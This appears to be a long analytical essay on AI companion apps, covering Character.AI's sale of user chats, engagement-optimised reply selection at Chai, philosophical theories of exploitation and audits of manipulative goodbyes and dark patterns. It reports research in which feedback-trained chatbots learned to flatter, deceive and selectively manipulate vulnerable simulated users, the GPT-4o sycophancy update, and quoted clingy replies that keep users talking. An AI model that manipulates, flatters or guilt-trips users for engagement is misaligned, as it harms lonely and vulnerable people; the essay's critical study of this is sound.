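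By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale of the chats. They quoted the company's privacy policy, which says "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and objected that the deal left the buyer free to ignore both that policy and users' deletion requests. They want the buyer to remain bound by the original commitments. The company argues that its policy already permits the transfer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the accounts and chats would move with the platform so people could keep using them. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards.

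Someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years might be distressed to lose the history, and would gain nothing from a rule that forced the company to destroy it. But that person could be given a choice. Rijo explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the sale instead depends on a court order that would move the chats without users' further consent. Users who object can delete their accounts, but they lose their characters if they do. After the auction, the company announced that it would exclude under-18 accounts, which meets part of the states' objection. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should also pause the sale of the models until it knows whether the company had the right to use the data behind them.

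The court has not yet ruled. The company expects to complete the sale at the end of December if the judge approves it. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, will have the right to buy the platform if the winning bidder does not complete the deal.

### How Chai selected for longer conversations

Company accounts show what engagement earns, but not how a company increases it. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai published an unusually clear description of one method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They took GPT-J, an openly available language model, and added a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies.

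They trained the reward model on what users had done in past conversations. Automatic labels recorded whether the user sent more messages after a given reply, and whether the user asked the app to try again, a sign that the reply had disappointed them. This produced many labels without anyone having to read the chats or ask users whether they were enjoying themselves.

The reward model learned to predict the label from these examples. Given the conversation so far and a possible reply, its score roughly estimated how likely the user was to continue after reading that reply. The live app used the reward model without changing GPT-J itself. GPT-J wrote several candidate replies, the reward model scored each one, and the app sent the reply with the highest score.

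Suppose a user writes that it is late and they should go to bed. Two candidate replies are a good-night message and a question about what their sister said on the phone. The question will get the higher score if people in past chats more often answered questions like it. The user then stays up a little longer, although nobody at the company has written a rule about what to say at bedtime. The same process will favour a reply that is simply funnier or more consistent with the plot of a story.

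Generating more candidate replies improves the best one, but by less each time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four replies will score about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. Generating 16 replies takes roughly four times as much computing as generating four. A company that selects replies this way pays for that computing to increase engagement, and will add more replies only while the extra use or loyalty is worth the cost.

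Irvine and colleagues tested the method on Chai's users through A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns people to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Each group had 10,000 new daily users. The reward model increased the average length of a conversation by up to 70%. Retention rose by more than 30% in relative terms, so if 10 of every 100 new users had previously come back, at least 13 now would.

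Because users were randomly assigned to versions, these results are strong evidence that the selection of replies kept people talking and brought them back. The researchers did not measure loneliness, sleep or regret, so the results don't show whether this was good for users.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-J was far weaker than the models companies use today. Chai's researchers then looked for cheaper ways to hold attention. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Lu and colleagues drew each reply in a conversation at random from one of three small models. In A/B tests over 30 days, this blend kept Chai's users more engaged than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 did. The result was attractive for companies with Character.AI's cost problem.

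### Models that learn to manipulate

As a further step, Irvine and colleagues had proposed retraining the language model, as well as the reward model, on the latest conversations. A model trained this way can learn new behaviours, including harmful ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

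Researchers used language models to play a chatbot's users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The simulated users rated the chatbot's behaviour, and the researchers repeatedly trained it towards conversations that had earned high ratings. The chatbot reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one conversation, it encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week at work.

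The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Simple arithmetic explains why training rewards this. Suppose harmful flattery raises a vulnerable user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 1. Flattering everyone would change the average rating by

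0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.88

Flattering only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.10. Training for high ratings therefore discourages general flattery but rewards the targeted kind.

Targeting vulnerable users also makes the behaviour hard to find. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

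The use of simulated users is a serious limitation, because a language model playing a lonely person may be easier to manipulate than a real person, or may reward different responses. The researchers also trained a small model intensively on one source of feedback, whereas companies normally combine several. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any companion on the market has learned it.

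El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. In one social media test, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled, even though the researchers had instructed the models to remain truthful. This study was also a simulation, so it shares the main weakness of the earlier one, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond chatbots that simulate therapy.

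### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

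OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the buttons' effect, so their exact contribution is uncertain.

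OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the checks OpenAI used to approve a release tested specifically for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

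In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (*New York Times*, November 2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the version OpenAI chose had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. They also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to please. If this account is right, OpenAI used return visits to help select a model that it withdrew within days as harmful.

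The episode is better evidence about commercial practice than the simulations, because real users supplied the feedback and a real company acted on it. Unlike in the simulations, the updated model flattered people so widely that the public noticed almost at once. A model that flattered only a small, vulnerable group would have attracted fewer complaints and might have stayed in use much longer.

### Inferring intent

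Chai's researchers gave engagement and retention as their goals, so the company clearly meant to keep people talking. That is different from intending to make them dependent. Novelists also want readers to stay up for another chapter, and few people would accuse them of exploitation for that alone.

OpenAI's account shows only that the company knew some testers were uneasy and released the update anyway because users liked it. The decision could have come from a wish to increase dependence or from a belief that a popular model was a better one. In an August 2025 post about its aims for ChatGPT, OpenAI said it looked at whether people returned as a sign that the product was useful, but dependence also brings people back.

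The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a company's intent is a poor test of safety. Their chatbot singled out vulnerable users although nobody had asked it to. A company could train a model on thumbs-up ratings in good faith, see its figures improve, and never learn that some of the improvement came from a few users the model was manipulating.

Stronger evidence of intent would come from records that companies seldom publish. These might show that a company measured distress alongside engagement, found that both rose, and kept the feature, or that it rejected a change that helped people sleep because it reduced their time in the app. Internal messages could show why the company made such choices, and lawsuits can force it to hand them over. Adams had no reason to discuss any of this in the declaration, which was meant to explain to a court why the money had run out.

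## What would make it exploitation

A pub landlord profits from regulars who would otherwise drink alone, and few people think this is unfair to them. So a critic who calls a companion company exploitative has to identify something unfair in how it profits from its users. Some philosophers judge this mainly by the terms of the deal, and others by the weakness of the person who accepts it.

### Unfair terms

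In 1996 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation need not involve harm or force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker agrees to the sale and is much better off for it, but the seller still seems to have taken unfair advantage. The hiker is worse off only compared with a fair sale. If Wertheimer is right, a companion company cannot rule out exploitation just by showing that its customers agreed to pay and are glad they did.

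A fair price is harder to define. One suggestion is that buyer and seller should share the gain equally. But by that standard, a hiker who values survival at $1 million and gets 99.9% of the gain is exploiting the seller. AI companions raise the same problem. A lonely person might value a month of conversation at $300 and pay $10 for it, and so keep nearly all the gain even if the company had manipulated them into subscribing.

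Wertheimer's standard is the price a product would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. John Locke made a similar distinction in 1695. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because the price reflected a general shortage, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

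Someone choosing a companion app for the first time is in an ordinary market, with many apps to compare. After two years they are more like Locke's captain, because only one company can supply the companion they know. Suppose that rival apps charge $10 a month and the company charges its long-standing users $25. If users could take their companions elsewhere, competition would push the price back towards $10. About $15 of the fee therefore comes from the user's bond with the companion rather than the cost or quality of the service.

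Pressure to buy is not always unfair. Someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but the shop has done nothing wrong. The buyer has a stronger complaint if someone stole the lunch, and an even stronger one if the shop's owner stole it. So it matters whether users simply grew fond of a companion or the company designed the app to make leaving hard.

Defenders of such sales also appeal to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. They argue that if a company has no duty to offer anyone a companion, and both sides agree and gain without hurting others, the deal cannot be morally worse than no deal. Most theorists of exploitation doubt this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With companions, what "no deal" means also changes over time. On the first day, it means the user's life goes on as before. Two years later, it means losing the companion,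 a loss the user faces only because they dealt with the company earlier. Paying $25 may be better than that loss and still leave the user worse off than if they had never downloaded the app.

### Taking advantage of vulnerability

Most philosophers think exploitation is wrong because it is unfair, although Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, argues that this view is untenable. The political philosopher Robert Goodin starts from a duty to protect the vulnerable. In his account, you exploit people when you play for advantage against them in situations where doing so is inappropriate. Those are situations where they have stopped playing for advantage themselves, are no match for you, are unfit to play at all, or have suffered a misfortune that gives you your advantage.

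Much of this applies to a user who confides in a companion after a bereavement. The user has stopped bargaining, as people do with friends, and knows far less about the app than the company does. The grief also gives the company a chance to profit. On Goodin's view, the company does wrong when it uses the user's loneliness to get more than it otherwise could. His view still allows companies to sell to lonely people, just as it allows a shop to sell a hungry person a sandwich at the usual price.

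Goodin holds that it makes no difference how someone became vulnerable. *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) objects that this creates a moral hazard, because people could take reckless risks and rely on others not to exploit them afterwards. The objection has some force in the case of gamblers and borrowers, but little in the case of lonely people who use AI companions, because hardly anyone would choose to become lonely in the expectation of being charged less for a subscription.

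Bhargava and Velasquez (2021), in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, argue that a company wrongfully exploits people when it takes advantage of their vulnerability, for its own ends, in a way that disrespects them. They argue that addictive social media meets all three conditions. The company earns advertising money from users' cravings and learns from each person's behaviour how to hold that person's attention for longer. Users thus help make the product more addictive to themselves, which Bhargava and Velasquez consider demeaning because it treats users' interests as if they did not count. Chai's users similarly supplied the data for the reward model that kept people talking, though Chai pooled data from many users.

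Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that the benefits of social media cannot justify the addiction, because companies could provide those benefits without addictive features such as endless scrolling. This argument is harder to apply to companions, because the same warmth and memory that comfort users also bind them to the companion. It works better against features that a company could easily remove while keeping the companion warm, such as pleading when the user says good night.

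They also argue that social media is hard to escape. A recovering gambler can avoid casinos, but few people can avoid the internet, where they constantly see reminders of social media. Most people can live without a companion app, but someone who relies on ChatGPT for comfort and also needs it at work has a harder time avoiding it.

Muldoon and Parke criticize the industry as a whole. They borrow the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but makes it harder to reach. In what they call "cruel companionship", the app rewards users for opening up, the company alone controls the relationship, and the companion replaces efforts that might have led to human friendship. They see this as a risk that follows from companies' incentives, not as something that happens to every user. An industry could therefore be exploitative in their sense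 even if no single sale looked unfair.

They argue in part that companies profit from loneliness caused by other people's decisions, such as cuts to mental health services. But profiting from someone else's wrongdoing is not always exploitation. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives the example of a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. A company that sells conversation at a normal price to people whose community centre has closed is like the builder. The accusation of exploitation would be more convincing if the company also kept those people lonely, and whether it does depends on how companions affect the rest of users' lives.

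Muldoon and Parke also object that a companion cannot care about the user in return. This limits the relationship but is not unfair in itself, since a novel cannot care about its reader either. It becomes unfair if the company has sold the relationship as something more, and Replika's slogan is "The AI companion who cares".

### Using dependence and neglecting it

Some complaints about companion companies concern what they take from dependent users, and others what they fail to provide. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) treats these as separate wrongs. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which sells AI assistants, but they still expect a lot from developers.

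Manzini and colleagues argue that a company exploits emotional dependence if it uses the bond to get users to believe or do something they would not otherwise have chosen. This violates users' autonomy, because people who cannot bear to part with an assistant are not free to weigh its suggestions. The user's anger and disappointment, which might restrain a manipulative friend, also have no effect on the assistant. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers test for emotional dependence and avoid designs that create it. They suggest a possible model in therapists, whose professional rules combine friendliness with emotional distance.

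Material dependence arises when giving up an assistant would cause practical difficulties. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a place on a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the developer then drops that feature, the person is left without either form of support. They call this a failure of care. A developer that lets people rely on its product for important needs should take steps to protect them if it has to withdraw the product.

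A company can fail to care for its users without exploiting them. If it closes its app because it has run out of money, it gains nothing from their distress. But if it sold annual plans to its most devoted users the week before, knowing it was about to close, it would also be exploiting them.

The boundary between exploiting users and failing to meet their needs is less clear for companions than for navigation. Manzini and colleagues treat Replika's removal of features in 2023 as a failure to meet users' needs, because people need companionship as well as practical help. But the change hurt users so much largely because they were emotionally attached to their companions. A company can therefore exploit a person's dependence by raising the price, and later fail the same person by withdrawing the service.

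### Consent, benefit and condescension

Many users would reject the suggestion that anyone is exploiting them. They are adults, they know they are talking to software, and they enjoy it. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that people engage with chatbots much as they do with characters in novels, through make-believe that can move them without deceiving them. They cite a woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, but the effects on her life were real. Another user compared the experience to reading romance novels.

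People already pay for comfort when they see a therapist, talk to their hairdresser or buy an affectionate dog. A therapist who charges by the hour also earns more from a client who never recovers, but few people would call therapy exploitation for that reason. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge research suggesting that companions can ease loneliness. It seems condescending to tell someone who is happier than they were a year ago that they are a victim. Bhargava and Velasquez recognise this danger, and describe paternalism as an insult because it implies that others know better than you what is good for you.

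These points are a good answer to the claim that selling companionship is exploitative in itself, but a weaker defence of particular practices. A user can know that Leo isn't real without knowing that the company chose a certain kind of message because it stops people from logging off. Users also agree to the terms before they become dependent, when they cannot know what dependence will be like. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes Goodin's view that duties towards dependent people "both precede and constrain any bargain".

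The comparison with therapists also counts against the companies. According to *Professional Responsibilities*, a summary of Goodin's views, professionals owe their clients strong duties because the clients are vulnerable to them, not only because of a contract. A company that markets its app as a confidant invites similar trust.

A charge of exploitation need not be condescending. Locke's captain is sensible to pay £5,000 for an anchor that will save the ship, and the criticism is of the seller. Similarly, one can respect a person's decision to subscribe and still object to how the company treats them afterwards. Wertheimer also distinguished whether a deal is wrong from whether anyone should prevent it. A ban on selling water in the desert could kill the hiker, and a ban on companions could take comfort away from people who have little else.

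### Manipulation that nobody intended

A company can also reply that it never meant to manipulate anyone. Language models learn from human writing, in which lovers sulk, beg and swear they cannot live without each other. A model that plays a girlfriend may plead at bedtime simply because girlfriends in fiction do. If exploitation has to be deliberate, nobody seems to have exploited the user.

Voinea and colleagues compare what different creators can do after they release their work. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, reports linked the novel to suicides among young men. Goethe could not watch people read it or alter the copies they owned. Video game developers can send out updates. A chatbot company can both change its product and monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that such companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm,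 even though they cannot control every reply.

Exploitation requires an unfair gain as well as responsibility for harm. On Ferguson's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, one party exploits another if it gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that its gains wrong the other. A company whose model starts pleading with users has probably not exploited anyone at first. Suppose that three months later the company learns from its own figures that the pleading keeps people up until 2 a.m. and sells subscriptions. If it then leaves the model unchanged, it can no longer say that the behaviour was an accident. Refusing to look at the figures would not excuse it either, because Ferguson's definition covers negligence. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, writing in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, similarly argue that the law on unconscionable dealing should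 cover careless as well as deliberate advantage-taking.

This reply does not cover, for example, a hobbyist who releases a model for others to run on home computers, because the hobbyist can neither monitor its use nor change the copies. Monitoring is also risky, because a company that analyses intimate conversations to protect dependent users could use the results to sell to them.

### Five signs

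The table lists five signs of exploitation that these arguments suggest a researcher or regulator could look for. Each has a possible innocent explanation, so no single sign proves exploitation.

| Sign | Possible evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company gains from dependence | Users who have tried and failed to cut down bring in more profit than others | They enjoy the product more |
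| The design increases dependence | In a randomised comparison, a feature makes it harder for people to cut down | The feature also makes the companion better |
| The app overrides users' own stated aims | A user sets a bedtime of 11 p.m. and the companion messages them at 11.30 | The user has changed their mind, or the app has a fault |
| Vulnerable users pay more | Grieving users see higher prices or more frequent offers | They cost more to serve |
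| The company makes leaving costly | Cancelling takes many steps, or users cannot take their chat history with them | Ending any valued relationship hurts |

Nearly every account of exploitation requires that the exploiter gain, but heavy use does not show that a company gains, since a subscription company can lose money on its most talkative users. The sign about payment comes from Locke's captain. It requires comparing prices and offers as well as total spending, because a bereaved user who buys more gems than others at the same price may simply want more gems.

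Overriding users' stated aims is the most telling sign of exploitation, because critics who point to it are judging the company by the users' own standard and so avoid the charge of condescension. Outsiders can also observe it. Monti and two colleagues each kept a diary while using the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023. One of them had set the relationship to "friend" and asked for an ordinary selfie, but Replika sent a blurred "romantic" one with a prompt to upgrade. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of app-store reviews that found about 800 complaints of Replika introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, and three diaries are too few to show how common such behaviour was. Both sets of reports also predate Replika 2.0.

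### An upgrade at midnight

In an invented example, a recently divorced subscriber pays $10 a month for a companion called Robin. They told the app when they joined that they wanted to be asleep by eleven and to start seeing friends again. At 11.40 one night, they write that nobody has phoned all week. Robin replies that it has recorded a message for them, and the app offers to play it if they upgrade to a $20 plan. The subscriber pays, listens and feels better.

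Other apps also charge $20 for voice. No employee wrote Robin's line, but the company's software makes the offer whenever a conversation becomes emotional, because tests showed that more people buy at such moments. Muldoon and Parke describe a real message much like Robin's, a locked recording sent with the words "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time".

Several of the signs are present. The company gains, and the app has ignored the subscriber's bedtime. Leaving has become slightly harder, because going back to the $10 plan now means giving up Robin's voice. Only a trial could show whether the voice makes people more dependent.

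Everyone sees the same price, but lonely users see the offer more often. Suppose each offer has a 6% chance of success. Someone who has one emotional conversation a month has a 6% chance of upgrading that month. For someone who has ten, the chance is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

On average, the lonelier user therefore spends nearly eight times as much on upgrades that month, although the company charges everyone the same prices.

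The price is fair by Wertheimer's standard because it matches what competitors charge. The subscriber might still complain of having too little information if the app created the recording only after they paid. Goodin would have reason to object even to an honest offer at a fair price, because the company took advantage of someone who was confiding in a friend and had stopped thinking like a customer.

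Bhargava and Velasquez's judgement would depend largely on whether the company had considered the subscriber's interests at all. If it tested how the offer's timing affected sales but never how it affected sleep, its conduct looks disrespectful in their sense. But their main argument is about addiction, and one purchase is not evidence of that. Manzini and colleagues would need to know how hard it was for the subscriber to refuse. If the subscriber could easily have put down the phone and gone to bed, the company took advantage of their sadness that evening but not of emotional dependence. Muldoon and Parke would see the offer as what they call emotional upselling, and would worry that the comfort itself makes it easier to put off seeing friends.

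Now suppose the app makes the same offer at noon the next day, in a plain notice about the $20 plan. Goodin's objection largely disappears, because the subscriber can think about the offer as a customer. Muldoon and Parke would still object to a business that sells intimacy in instalments. But the noon offer looks like ordinary commerce, which suggests that the midnight offer is wrong mostly because of when and how Robin makes it.

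A company that believed customers who bought the upgrade at midnight really wanted it could ask them to confirm the purchase the next morning, before taking any money. If nearly all of them confirmed, the company would have a good answer to the accusation of exploitation. If half declined, it would know that many of its midnight sales depended on a temporary mood.

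## Tests of how the apps keep users talking

Robin is fictional, but researchers can test real companions by signing up as customers, following a script and recording the replies. Several have looked for dark patterns, designs that benefit the company by steering users against their own intentions. Goodbyes are a good test because a user who writes "I'm going to head off now" has stated an intention, and anyone can check whether the app's reply encourages them to stay.

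### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Nearly a quarter of the users they studied on three apps did, and goodbyes were more common after long conversations.

The researchers then audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. A simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and opened new accounts or conversations so earlier chats would not affect the results. Two people sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and agreed on nearly every reply.

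The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The table shows how often each tactic appeared on the other five apps. Some replies used two tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Replies per 1,000 goodbyes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
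| Claiming that the companion will suffer | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Demanding an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Holding the user back | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 12 |

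An early abstract of the paper put the overall rate at 43%, and the discussion in a later version still says "nearly half". The counts for the five apps add up to 374 replies in 1,000, or 37.4%. Later summaries agree with the lower figure: Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported more than 37%, and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas, gave "over one-third".

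The rate also depends on what counts as manipulation. Few guests would feel manipulated if a host said "You're leaving already?" at the door. If the researchers had treated that tactic as harmless, the overall rate would have fallen to about 25% of goodbyes.

### What keeps people in the conversation

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies keep users talking. They paid 1,161 people to talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. Each participant then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and the participant could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

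The first two columns of figures below come from this experiment. The last two come from a separate one, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and how liable they thought the company should be.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
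| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Companion will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Hint of something unsaid | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer. The hint of something unsaid worked best by far, leading to almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure of "14x" appears to count only the increase.

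In absolute terms, the hint added 82 seconds. Someone who said goodbye every night and got such a hint every time would spend about 41 extra minutes a month on the app. With the invented figures used earlier, an advertising rate of $0.08 an hour and a computing cost of $0.05, an ad-funded company would make two cents from those minutes, and a company with a flat subscription would lose about three. The extra minutes are worth little in themselves, so such replies would pay only if they also brought people back more often, discouraged them from cancelling or led them to buy something, none of which the experiment measured.

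De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. Angry participants wrote more without staying significantly longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

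The researchers then read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters, the participant again said they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite, including more than half of those whom Jessie had told "I need you!" One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that the replies keep users talking. The researchers assigned the replies at random, but they could not assign curiosity or anger, and participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended. Someone who had stayed for five minutes might have concluded that they had been curious.

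The neutral reply also makes the comparison less informative. It wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites the user to ask what it is. A friendly question such as "Bye! Are you doing anything nice tonight?" might have produced some of the same effect, and including one would have made the comparison fairer. The experiment shows that people stay when a chatbot keeps the conversation open, but not how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure.

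In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The tactic can therefore work on users who are not attached to the companion. This result may not apply to people who have talked to the same companion for a year, for whom guilt could matter much more than it did with Jessie.

### What the company risks

In the experiment on reactions to the company, the most forceful replies harmed it most. Holding the user back raised the intention to quit from 46 to 74, and claiming that the companion would suffer raised it to 70. Both also made people more willing to criticise the app to others and to say that its maker deserved to be sued. The hint, which kept people in the conversation longest, had no measurable effect on any of these ratings and so seemed to harm the company least.

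The idea for this experiment came partly from participants in the main experiment. After the chatbot, Jessie, refused to let them go, some complained on Reddit that it was "clingy" or "possessive". One compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

The ratings are a poor guide to how many customers a company would lose. Participants had no companion to give up; they read one exchange with an invented app called Companiona, and even those who saw the neutral farewell rated their intention to quit at 46 out of 100. A devoted user might find "I need you" flattering, or might be hurt by it and stay anyway. The liability score is also hard to interpret, since it was 58 even when the chatbot had done nothing wrong. Some participants may have been expressing a general view that AI companies should be held responsible for their products.

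De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when a chatbot uses this kind of hint. But participants in the experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell when asked. They may have noticed because they were reading someone else's conversation, or because the question prompted them. The manipulation does not seem to have bothered them enough to make them want to leave.

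According to the HBS AI Institute, users made curious by a hint are less inclined to keep talking if they sense that the app is trying to manipulate them. If so, users who have learned to recognise "one more thing" as a trick might find it easier to end the conversation.

### Role-play or design?

A companion that grabs the user's arm may be playing a role the user wanted. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked popular characters at random from those on the screen. Many people use such characters for improvised stories, in which a jealous lover is supposed to act jealous. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* mentions a Character.AI character called "possessive boyfriend". A user who chooses that character has little reason to complain if it objects when they go to bed.

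Role-play does not easily explain Replika's 31%, because Replika has no catalogue of characters and the auditors had created new profiles. It also does not explain why the rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie were about twice the rate on Character.AI, since all three offered popular characters. The companies may have used different models or instructions, or displayed different kinds of character first. The company makes those choices even when a user wrote the character.

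Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a chatbot can let people leave, but it does not have to play a lover. A better test would give several apps the same two written characters, one described as clingy and the other as easy-going. If the easy-going character also pleaded with users to stay, the app or its model would be responsible. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training for engagement, developers' instructions or something the model picked up by accident. They also question whether designers know how common it is.

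The audit covered only the first few minutes of each relationship. The Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. A companion that has played someone's wife for months may respond to a goodbye differently from one that has exchanged four messages with a stranger. The percentages also describe the apps as they were in 2025. Luka has since rebuilt Replika, and Character.AI has stopped developing its own large models.

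### Shops, levels and subscription screens

Companies can also influence users through buttons, prices and notifications. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied these by working through five apps screen by screen in November 2025. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focused on simulated relationships and let people customise their companion: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

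The researchers recorded a scripted visit to each app in three stages. First, they created an account and a companion. Second, they explored everything available without paying. Third, they bought some of the app's currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and cancelled. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what messages it would send. Two researchers independently marked the recordings of the second and third stages, using a list of questions about such things as missing information and oversized buttons, and then compared their notes.

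Rauh and colleagues defined a dark pattern as something that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, regardless of the designer's intent. They counted 276 dark patterns, which the table divides into problems with the information an app gives, problems with the choices it offers and other dark patterns. The last column gives the number of times an app presented its character as human, for example by claiming to have feelings or to have been out for a walk.

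| App | Information | Choices | Other | All dark patterns | Character presented as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |

Many of these dark patterns are also common in free mobile games. More than half of the problems with choices were lopsided designs, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". All five apps had their own currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much they are spending. Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so that users would see the prices whenever they collected it. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat.

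Other designs depend on the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories, then asked them to upgrade when they tried to view those memories. Replika showed the companion in the background of its subscription screen, and the companion reacted warmly when the user bought something for it. Replika also kept a "diary" of what the companion had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. Three of the apps gave the relationship a level that rose with use and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

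All five apps encouraged regular visits through rewards, notifications or a companion that said it had been worried. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Four of the apps did not clearly explain how to cancel a subscription, one of the signs of exploitation suggested earlier.

The researchers also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's character asked why the user wanted to "cancel our chats". HiWaifu's character sounded a little hurt but walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of an expressionless face. One reply from each app is too few to compare them, and questions like Replika's are common on ordinary cancellation forms.

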